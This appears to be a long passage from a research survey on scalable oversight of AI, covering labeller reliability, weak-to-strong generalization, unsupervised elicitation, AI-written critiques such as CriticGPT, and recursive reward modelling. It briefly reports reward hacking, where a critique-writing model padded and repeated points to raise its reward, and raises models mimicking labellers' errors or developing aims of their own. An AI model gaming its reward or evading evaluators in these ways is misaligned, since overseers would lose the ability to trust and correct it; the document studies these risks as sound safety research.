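Human critiques are expensive, so most datasets don't have them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000 came with a critique. They trained a second model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and then applied it to the other 48,000 pairs. If a critique gets m of these points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

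score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. If it had omitted both, it would have scored 0.75, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does.

The table gives average accuracy over seven reward-model benchmarks, for two base models.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
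| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this test the earlier method made almost no difference, although Wang and colleagues had reported consistent gains in their own experiments. The improvement from EnGRICH carried over to policies. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy scored 15.2 before training, 19.2 after training against the verdict-only reward model, and 21.4 after training against EnGRICH. The reward model's accuracy kept rising with more human critiques.

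Critiques could remove errors that arise when a reward model learns the wrong reason for a preference, such as favouring an answer for its length when the labeller chose it for its accuracy. They can't help when the labeller has missed a flaw, because the labeller will then defend the wrong choice in the critique. Some of EnGRICH's gain may have come from a stronger AI, since Li and colleagues had a large language model turn the human critiques into lists of points.

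### Giving reliable labellers more weight

Developers can also keep every label and trust some labellers more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the common approach of adding a reliability figure k for each labeller to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r(A) − r(B))))

If A leads by 2, a labeller with k = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, while one with k = 0.25 chooses it only 62% of the time. The reward model therefore treats a surprising choice by the second labeller as weaker evidence.

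Without gold labels, it is hard to tell which labellers are reliable. Huang and colleagues adapted a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right answers from everyone's votes, rates each labeller by how well they match those answers, then estimates the answers again with more weight on the better labellers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. If errors are independent, the ideal weight for a labeller who is right with probability p is log[p / (1 − p)], so one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five people together who are each right 60% of the time.

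The average MultiPref labeller had an estimated reliability of 0.65, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among "A", "B" and "tie". Huang and colleagues used the new labels and weights to train policies directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 improved, though many of the gains were small. The method also classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally, and left them out of training, so part of the benefit may have come from dropping disputed pairs.

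Labellers' reliability is harder to estimate when they choose between only two options. *REALM* (2026) introduced a method that ranked labellers correctly by reliability in all 15 tests. On tasks with more than two options, it gave estimates between 0.81 and 0.99 for labellers whose true reliability was 0.9. On a task with two options, it estimated the reliable labeller's reliability at only 0.28.

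Shared errors cause a worse problem, because the method judges each labeller against the consensus. Suppose one person in the example is right on 90% of the ordinary comparisons and on all 200 misleading ones, or 92% overall. With enough votes, the consensus is wrong on every misleading comparison, so this person matches it only 72% of the time. A typical labeller, who is right 78% of the time, matches it 86% of the time, so the method would give the best labeller less weight than the others.

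Other methods estimate how reliable each comparison is. *RE-PO* (2025) infers the probability that each label is correct, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) estimates how likely a label is to be reversed from the features of the pair. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) adjusts the weight of each comparison to get the best results on a separate validation set. This could correct an error the labellers share if experts labelled the validation set, but not if the same labellers did.

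A developer who knows where labellers go wrong can adjust the formula for those errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a labeller's judgment is likely to match their actual values, given gaps in their knowledge. The resulting reward models put more weight on factual accuracy. In the worked example, the developer would give little weight to labels on misleading comparisons, and would need some way to recognise those comparisons.

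### When experts run out

The main objection is that experts are useful only while they can judge the work. As AI improves, even the best available people will misjudge more comparisons, and better instructions or higher pay will not change that. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of cases, and models have improved since.

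Supporters of better labelling can reply that most labels today are far from this limit. A judgment that takes at most five minutes and costs at most 70 cents is weak evidence of what a specialist could do with an hour. Experts may also be able to recognise work that is better than they could produce, as the labellers of Reddit summaries did.

The reply is convincing for everyday requests, where a qualified person can look up the facts or run the code. It is weaker for the long professional tasks that companies now use AI for. Careful experts disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons between responses to those tasks, and nobody knows how much of the disagreement is due to error rather than taste. Nobody has measured what share of current training labels a good expert could correct, either. Where even experts are wrong more often than right, knowledge of the correct answer would have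 to come from something other than human labels.

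## The view that a strong model can become more accurate than its labellers

That other source could be the model itself. Before it sees any preference labels, a large language model has trained on more law, medicine and code than any labeller could read. Burns and colleagues argued that a model able to write complicated code should already contain good information about whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to train the model to use that information to pick out good code, rather than teach it what good code is, and flawed labels may do that well enough.

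One concern is that training also rewards a model for copying the labels' mistakes. Proponents of this view hope the model will learn the right rule before it learns those mistakes.

### Small models teaching large ones

To test this, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. In each pair, the small model learned from gold labels on half of a dataset, then labelled the other half to train the large model.

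| Task | What the models had to do | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Choose between two labels, such as right and wrong | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

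The student was more accurate than its teacher in almost every pairing, so the accuracy of the labels did not cap the model's. But the results were worst on the task closest to this report's question, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

Random errors in the test labels can't explain the low PGR, because they shrink every difference between two models' scores by the same factor, which cancels out of the PGR. Shared errors might explain some of it, because the gold labels for this task were people's own choices, so a student that corrected labellers' shared mistakes would score lower. Burns and colleagues left the difference between the tasks as an open question.

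Outperforming the teacher can also be a low standard. In chess, some student models trained on labels from much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same models had solved without any puzzle training.

### Letting the student overrule its teacher

Burns and colleagues got better results on the language benchmarks by letting the student trust its own judgment. With their "confidence loss", the student no longer trains towards the teacher's label alone but towards a mixture:

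target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict on an answer is 1 if it ranks the answer in the half of the batch most likely to be right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 20% chance of being right and the student's verdict is 1. If the verdict's weight, α, is 0.75, the training target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Ordinary training, which uses only the teacher's label, would pull the student towards 0.20.

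For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student starts by learning only from the teacher's labels. Once α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training, the target always favours the student's own answer, however confident the teacher is. The method therefore relies on the student learning the task early and being right more often than the teacher when they disagree.

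With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with it than without it, presumably because they had less knowledge to rely on.

Other methods helped on chess and reward modelling. In chess, Burns and colleagues had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This improved the results, especially for large students, but did not help with reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised PGR for reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 30–40%, but they used gold labels to find that moment, and a developer who had those labels could train on them instead.

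### When a student corrects its teacher

A student is likely to correct a mistake if copying it would mean getting other examples wrong too. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this and tested it on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. The rule would mislabel a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time.

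A student model that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on the two words, and it learns nothing more. A student model that represents each review's meaning would place the mislabelled review near other complaints about wasted time, most of which are labelled correctly. To repeat the mistake, it would have to get those reviews wrong too.

If the student gives a review and its paraphrases the same verdict, a simplified form of the result is

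student's error ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c)

where a is the teacher's error rate and d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. The quantity c measures how closely the correctly labelled reviews are connected to the mislabelled ones. Any large enough group that makes up a share s of the correctly labelled reviews must have paraphrases among at least c × s of the mislabelled ones.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
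|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error (a) | 11% | 33% |
| Disagreement with teacher (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Connection (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper limit from the formula | 9% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

For negative reviews, the limit on the student's error is below the teacher's error, so the student must be more accurate than the teacher, and it was. The formula doesn't guarantee any improvement for positive reviews, where the student was slightly less accurate than its teacher.

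Mistakes that human labellers share may often resemble the second case. If labellers tend to choose the more confident answer, the comparisons in which confidence misleads them are similar and have the same wrong label, and a model can easily learn to prefer the confident answer.

The mistakes of small models seem harder to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. In tests with artificial mistakes, the students corrected more of those that were hard to imitate.

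The length of training also matters, because a student that could copy every mistake its teacher makes may still learn the general pattern first. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed this in simple networks that learn only their last layer. They split the teacher's output into components and found that by time t a very wide student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each one, where ψ is larger for broad patterns than for fine irregularities. Suppose ψ is 1 for the true pattern and 0.01 for the teacher's errors. At t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the pattern and 5% of the errors, but by t = 500 it has learned 99% of the errors as well.

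If training stops at the right time, the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's. On a scale where 1 is the error of always answering zero, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette proved that no stopping time can improve on this squared rate. The result assumes that the network's random features behave like Gaussian ones and that the true pattern has a single level of complexity. When a pattern mixes simple and complex parts, the best time to stop may differ for each part, and the gain can be smaller.

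*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes how a student model can learn something its teacher could not. For example, a teacher might recognise dogs only by their faces. Many photos show both a face and a tail, so the student repeatedly sees correct labels on pictures with tails and can learn to recognise tails too. It can then identify dogs in photos that show only a tail, where the teacher was guessing. In the paper, a student trained on plenty of data reached almost zero error while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's labels. When training continued until the student matched every label, its error rose to about the teacher's level.

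Like more training, more labels can remove a student's advantage over its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a student that is no larger than its teacher and trains to the end. The student still beats the teacher if the number of teacher labels is in an intermediate range, because too few labels contain too little signal and too many pass on the teacher's errors. They point to large experiments with language models in which extra teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

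*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training too long on weak labels, but it is hard to know when to stop. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 points when they chose the stopping point with gold labels instead of the teacher's labels.

### Why a more accurate teacher may not be a better one

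If students filter out some mistakes and inherit others, a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what the student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for students that learn in a linear way. In their main case,

student's error = its error with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

They give an example in which the average teacher error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen, for instance, if the student's error with perfect labels were 2 and the teacher's error consisted of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. The student's error would be 2 + 1 = 3 if it inherited only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its teacher's, if it inherited only the large part.

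Li and Cai also proved that unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine which teacher to prefer. In one of their examples, a student does worse than its teacher in one situation and better in another, although every input and every teacher label is the same in both. A few gold labels can resolve this. With m teachers and n gold labels of +1 or −1, one simple method of weighting the teachers adds at most (m − 1)/n in extra squared error on average. For five teachers and 400 gold labels, that limit is 0.01. The number of gold labels needed doesn't depend on how complex the student is.

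So far the evidence comes from linear models and synthetic data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. Nobody has measured this correlation for human labellers.

### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

A developer who can't get a better teacher may be able to select the current teacher's more reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct. The network's input is the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer, which can contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to five other sets, and kept only the labels it rated highest. With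 a teacher that was right 53% of the time, about 98% of the labels they kept were correct.

The table gives average accuracy on those five benchmarks.

| | OLMo2-13B, taught by a 1B model | Qwen3-14B, taught by a 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
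| Trained on gold labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The OLMo2 student also shows that PGR can overstate a method's benefit. Its PGR with randomly chosen labels is 83%, but nearly all of that predates training, because the untrained student already performed far better than its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore count only the improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, randomly chosen labels recovered 12% of the improvement gold labels would have produced, and trusted labels recovered 96%.

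The filter made less difference on competition mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 18.9% before training. After training, it scored 26.0% with unfiltered labels, 26.6% with trusted labels and 27.4% with gold labels, although its teacher scored only 4.3%. Results like these suggest that training mostly brings out abilities the student already had.

The method works less well when the task changes format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the teacher's internal activity, so it can't be applied directly to human labellers. Developers can record how long people take or how sure they say they are, but Burns and colleagues found that selecting labels by the teacher's stated confidence stopped helping once about 70–80% of the labels were right.

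### Training with no outside labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took the argument to its conclusion and did without the teacher. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label the data itself. It looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole, using this score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

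The first term is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. This tends to happen when the labels follow a single concept that the model has already learned. The second term penalises logical conflicts, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims to mark true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
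2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The four claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, four of which avoid contradictions. Suppose that when claims 2 and 4 are marked true and the others false, the model gives each label a 90% probability after seeing the other three. The log probabilities add up to −0.42, and multiplying by α, which usually starts at 50, gives a score of −21. If the reverse labelling gets only 60% for each label, because it clashes with what the model has learned about harm, its score is −102.

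Marking all four claims true is useless, but it would still score highest. After three "true" labels, the model may assign 95% probability to a fourth, which gives −10 for the first term. The two contradictions, each counted in both directions, lower the score only to −14. ICM therefore repairs contradictions before it scores a new label, rather than relying on the penalty alone.

Trying every combination is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

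1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

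The last rule keeps the search from getting stuck early. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 0.04% chance after 1,000 steps. The search can also correct earlier labels. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

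| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) |

The blog posts are the clearest case of a model being more accurate than the people who might have labelled its training data. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own profiles, and five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. The researchers chose the task to measure a hidden ability, not to improve it. A model shown human labels did much worse than ICM, but that comparison is less informative because the model had only 48 labels, of which just 54% were right.

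The result on helpful replies doesn't show that the model judges helpfulness better than most people do. Each training label came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes of four people, so ICM may have done better only because it avoided the random errors in single labels.

Wen and colleagues also made random changes to gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given those labels did substantially worse than models given ICM's. This fits Li and Cai's argument that accuracy alone doesn't determine what a student learns, since ICM's mistakes presumably suit the model's existing concepts.

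ICM fails when the model has no basis for predicting what the developer wants. In a test designed to be impossible, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model received only an instruction to judge which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, inferring what people want always requires some outside assumption. ICM relies on the assumption that people use "better" or "harmless" in the sense the model has already learned, so someone has to specify what they want when they mean something else.

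In the largest test, Wen and colleagues trained chat assistants based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They first had the pretrained model label which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They used a faster version of ICM, in which the model trains on most of the labels, relabels the rest, and repeats. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products, and used each reward model to train an assistant.

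On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. The scores came from a reward model for the larger Claude 4 Opus, so the result depends on that reward model's accuracy.

The human-supervised reward model was more accurate than the ICM one on a standard benchmark. On two difficult parts of it, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Those labels evidently contained information that the model couldn't supply on its own. With only 512 human labels, however, the ICM model was ahead by 6 points.

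*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. For each step, the method multiplies the probability a language model gives to that step being wrong by the probabilities it gives to each earlier step being correct. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 of being correct. The probability that the first mistake is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the probability of no mistake is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25.

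One method has a language model score many solutions together, so that each serves as an example for the next, and then trains a reward model on the scores. The reward model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging each solution separately. The base model had already been instruction-trained, so the method avoids human labels only for the individual steps.

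### Whether people's mistakes are harder to correct

In most of these experiments a small model stands in for the human labeller, which may make the problem look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. A strong student may have trouble reproducing a small model's odd mistakes but easily reproduce common human ones. It could then learn to answer as a labeller would, even when it could give a better answer.

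The test on common misconceptions is somewhat reassuring. Its questions invite false answers that many people believe, and those answers must be common in the text Llama learned from. ICM's labels still led to 91% accuracy, so the concept the model settled on was evidently closer to the truth than to popular belief. But people have already written down the right answers to these questions. Later stress tests of unsupervised methods and Anthropic's work with automated researchers are relevant to tasks that nobody can check.

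Burns and colleagues also noted that their students may have seen good human answers to similar questions during pretraining, whereas no text will contain superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. They therefore ran a small experiment with images, using a student that had seen no labels in pretraining. Its teacher, an older image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on gold labels, which is a PGR of 42%. This suggests that weak supervision can also elicit abilities that a model develops without human examples, at least for recognising objects.

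A more direct test would use human labellers whose mistakes experts can identify. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- and nine-year-olds label data for the strongest available models.

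## The view that AI should help people grade

Developers could help labellers make fewer mistakes instead of hoping that a strong student will correct flawed labels. Someone who reads 200 lines of code may not notice that the program deletes the wrong file, but can often confirm the bug quickly once a comment marks the line. If an AI system writes such comments, people may be able to grade work that is too long or too technical for them to check alone.

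Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, co-authored four of the papers behind this view, from a 2018 proposal to a 2024 experiment on ChatGPT's training data.

### Critiques that help labellers find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, an answer gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

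The researchers trained a language model on human demonstrations to write such critiques. Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or with eight of the model's critiques. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. They also criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

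Labellers would produce the same figures if they accepted bad criticism. To rule this out, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it (each figure has a standard error of 5 points). The people who planted the flaws also judged the labellers' other criticisms. They considered 71% valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

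Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that the researchers describe as fairly easy for people. Critiques were also no easier to compare than summaries, which is a difficulty for a method that relies on people to tell good criticism from bad. Labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, the same rate as for which of two summaries was better.

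### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic model can help graders only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model can detect flawed answers with how well it can explain the flaws to a person.

One experiment compared two ways of choosing between two answers that a model wrote to the same question. The first keeps the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed. The second has the model critique each answer, and keeps the answer whose critique a person finds less serious. If the model's ratings lead to better choices than its critiques do, some of its information about quality is not reaching the person.

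Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are flawless. In random pairs of its answers, both are flawless 36% of the time and exactly one is flawless 48% of the time. If the model's ratings pick the flawless answer in 80% of those mixed pairs, the chosen answer is flawless 74% of the time overall (36 + 0.8 × 48). If the critiques lead to the right choice in only 65% of mixed pairs, the chosen answer is flawless 67% of the time, so the gap is 7 points.

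Saunders and colleagues found that the model's ratings led to better choices than its critiques on summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models, so larger models did not get better at explaining what they could detect. Where the ratings did better, the model may not always have found a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognise the writing style of someone whose answers often contain flaws.

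### Training a critic on planted bugs

In 2022, people found the model's critiques much less helpful than human ones. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues reported the opposite for computer code with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they trained with RLHF to write critiques.

This training has an obvious difficulty, because contractors who can't find the bugs in a program can't easily tell which critique of it is best. The researchers got around this by having contractors plant the bugs themselves:

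1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and writes an explanation of it.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times, to confirm that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor ranks three AI critiques and their own explanation.
4. The rankings then serve as the human feedback for RLHF.

The contractors rank the critiques well because they already know the answer. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

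A search step then controls how long the critiques are. It generates 28 candidates and keeps the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + L × number of code passages criticised

Suppose a critique with two points scores 1.0 and one with five points scores 0.4. Adding L for each point gives the short critique the higher total if L is 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9) and the long one the higher total if L is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

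Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. They could see a description of the known bug while comparing critiques, so their preferences are better evidence of quality than ordinary preference judgments.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one labeller had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

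The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect criticism. If most of the lowered ratings were right, the critic probably found some errors that a second labeller would also have missed, but the experiment can't show how many.

CriticGPT's reviews included non-existent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. To see whether people could filter these out, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a draft review containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting reviews were much more complete than those people wrote alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false alarms.

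Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with long lists when they trained reward models to write critiques. At first they rewarded a critique for each of a human critic's points it covered. Their model learned to write far too many points, which raised its reward during training but lowered its benchmark scores. They switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched points, but after long training the model began to repeat the same critique. They then instructed the grading model to check for repetition first.

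### When every labeller reads the same critic

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved labels because a proper comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies. They also noted that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 800 ordinary and 200 misleading comparisons, a critic explains the real flaw in 120 of the misleading ones but invents a flaw in the better answer in 40 of the ordinary ones.

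| Comparisons | What the critic does | Labellers who choose correctly | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 ordinary | Nothing that changes their choice | 90% | Right |
| 40 ordinary | Invents a flaw in the better answer | 40% | Wrong |
| 120 misleading | Explains the real flaw | 80% | Right |
| 80 misleading | Nothing that changes their choice | 30% | Wrong |

The share of correct labels rises from 78% to 82%, and the accuracy limit for a reward model that learns the majority view rises from 80% to 88%. The critic removes 120 shared errors and adds 40 new ones.

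If the 40 false alarms have nothing in common, the reward model may average them out. But if the critic always makes the same false complaint, such as calling a safe function insecure, the reward model can learn to penalise that function. Adding labellers would not help, because they would all read the same complaint. The damage depends on how readily people accept bad advice from an AI.

### Recursive reward modelling

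As AI work becomes more complex, people may no longer be able to tell whether the critic itself is right. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training assistants in a sequence, so that people always have help with the next judgment:

1. Train an assistant, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a task that people can grade alone.
2. Have people grade the work of a second system, A₂, on a harder task with A₁'s help. Use those grades to train A₂ in the same way.
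3. Have people grade A₃ on a still harder task with A₂'s help, and so on.

An AI assistant might summarise long documents, supply background facts or solve a small part of the problem. Its task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the system it helps people grade. People still give the grades that train each reward model, but they leave more and more of the details to the assistants.

One of the authors' examples is an AI that runs experiments and writes a research paper, with another AI to review it. Adding a third AI that checks individual numbers gives this sequence:

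| System | Task | How a person grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Say whether a number follows from the data | Repeats the calculation |
| Reviewer | Say whether the experiments support the conclusion | Reads the review and has the checker test the numbers behind it |
| Researcher | Run the experiments and write the paper | Reads the paper together with the reviewer's report |

Suppose the researcher reports that a drug shortens hospital stays by 20%, and the reviewer objects that the whole effect comes from one hospital. A person who could not assess the trial without help can ask for the result with that hospital excluded. If the effect falls to 2%, the person gives the paper a low grade, and the researcher's reward model learns from that grade.

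The method assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Some problems in computer science seem to fit this assumption. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, since judging the answer "no" may require solving the problem. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

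Saunders and colleagues warn that some tasks do not break down into easier ones. Evaluating a plan to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

People also have to grade every aspect that matters. If nobody checks whether the researcher treated its patients safely, training could make it treat them less safely without lowering any grade. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

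### How errors may pass between levels

Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the system it helps to grade. A simple formula shows what is at stake:

error at one level = e + s × error at the level below

Here e is the new error that each level adds, and s is how much of the error below carries over. With e at 5%, the results are:

| s | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | After many levels |
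|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | Settles at 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 5% | 11% | 18.2% | 26.8% | Grows faster |

If people or other assistants catch half of the inherited mistakes, the total stays limited no matter how many levels there are. But s can be greater than 1 if one wrong calculation spoils several reviews. Leike and colleagues suggest lowering s by using groups of assistants, or by training some assistants to look for the others' mistakes.

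In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) called it "a very open question" whether recursive reward modelling would do what people want. The method uses models trained to earn high rewards at every level, and some of them might not only make mistakes but also develop aims of their own. In a related proposal, by contrast, an AI only learns to imitate a person who can consult earlier versions of that AI, so in theory the end result resembles a huge committee of people.

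### How much of this researchers have built

The closest early test is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A program splits each book into about 200 passages on average, and a model summarises each passage. The model then summarises the summaries in groups, typically over three rounds, until one summary remains.

At each stage, labellers compare two summaries of the same input. They don't need to read the whole book, because the input above the lowest level consists of shorter summaries. The researchers estimated that having someone read a whole book for each label would have cost over 50 times as much.

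For the final test, labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

Errors did build up, and summaries of whole books scored well below summaries from any single stage. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

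Labellers following the rules would not have caught this mistake at a later stage, because Wu and colleagues asked them to compare each summary only with its direct input. A higher-level summary that repeats the proposal is faithful to that input, so it deserves a good grade under those rules. Nothing at the higher levels reduces s for errors of this kind.

Training at the higher levels also brought little benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole process. The last model that the researchers trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers regard the project as a form of recursive reward modelling, since the lower summaries help people judge the higher ones. But every level involved the same kind of work, so the project did not test a sequence of assistants with different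 jobs.

A later paper, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), tested whether judging gets easier from one level to the next. In the study, 32 graduates answered exam questions, critiqued pairs of each other's answers, and then critiqued pairs of critiques, giving their own final answer at each stage. Because a critique of critiques draws on the work of five people, the researchers compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

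| Stage | Maths, one person | Maths, equal effort | English, one person | English, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 66.3% | 81.8% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Critiquing two answers | 82.5% | 86.6% | 58.1% | 60.8% |
| Critiquing two critiques | 90.6% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 60.9% |

Much of the apparent improvement came from having more people work on each question. Across five subjects, critiques of critiques beat an equal-effort vote on answers by 2 to 9 percentage points and an equal-effort vote on critiques by 0 to 4 points. One question was worth 1.6 points.

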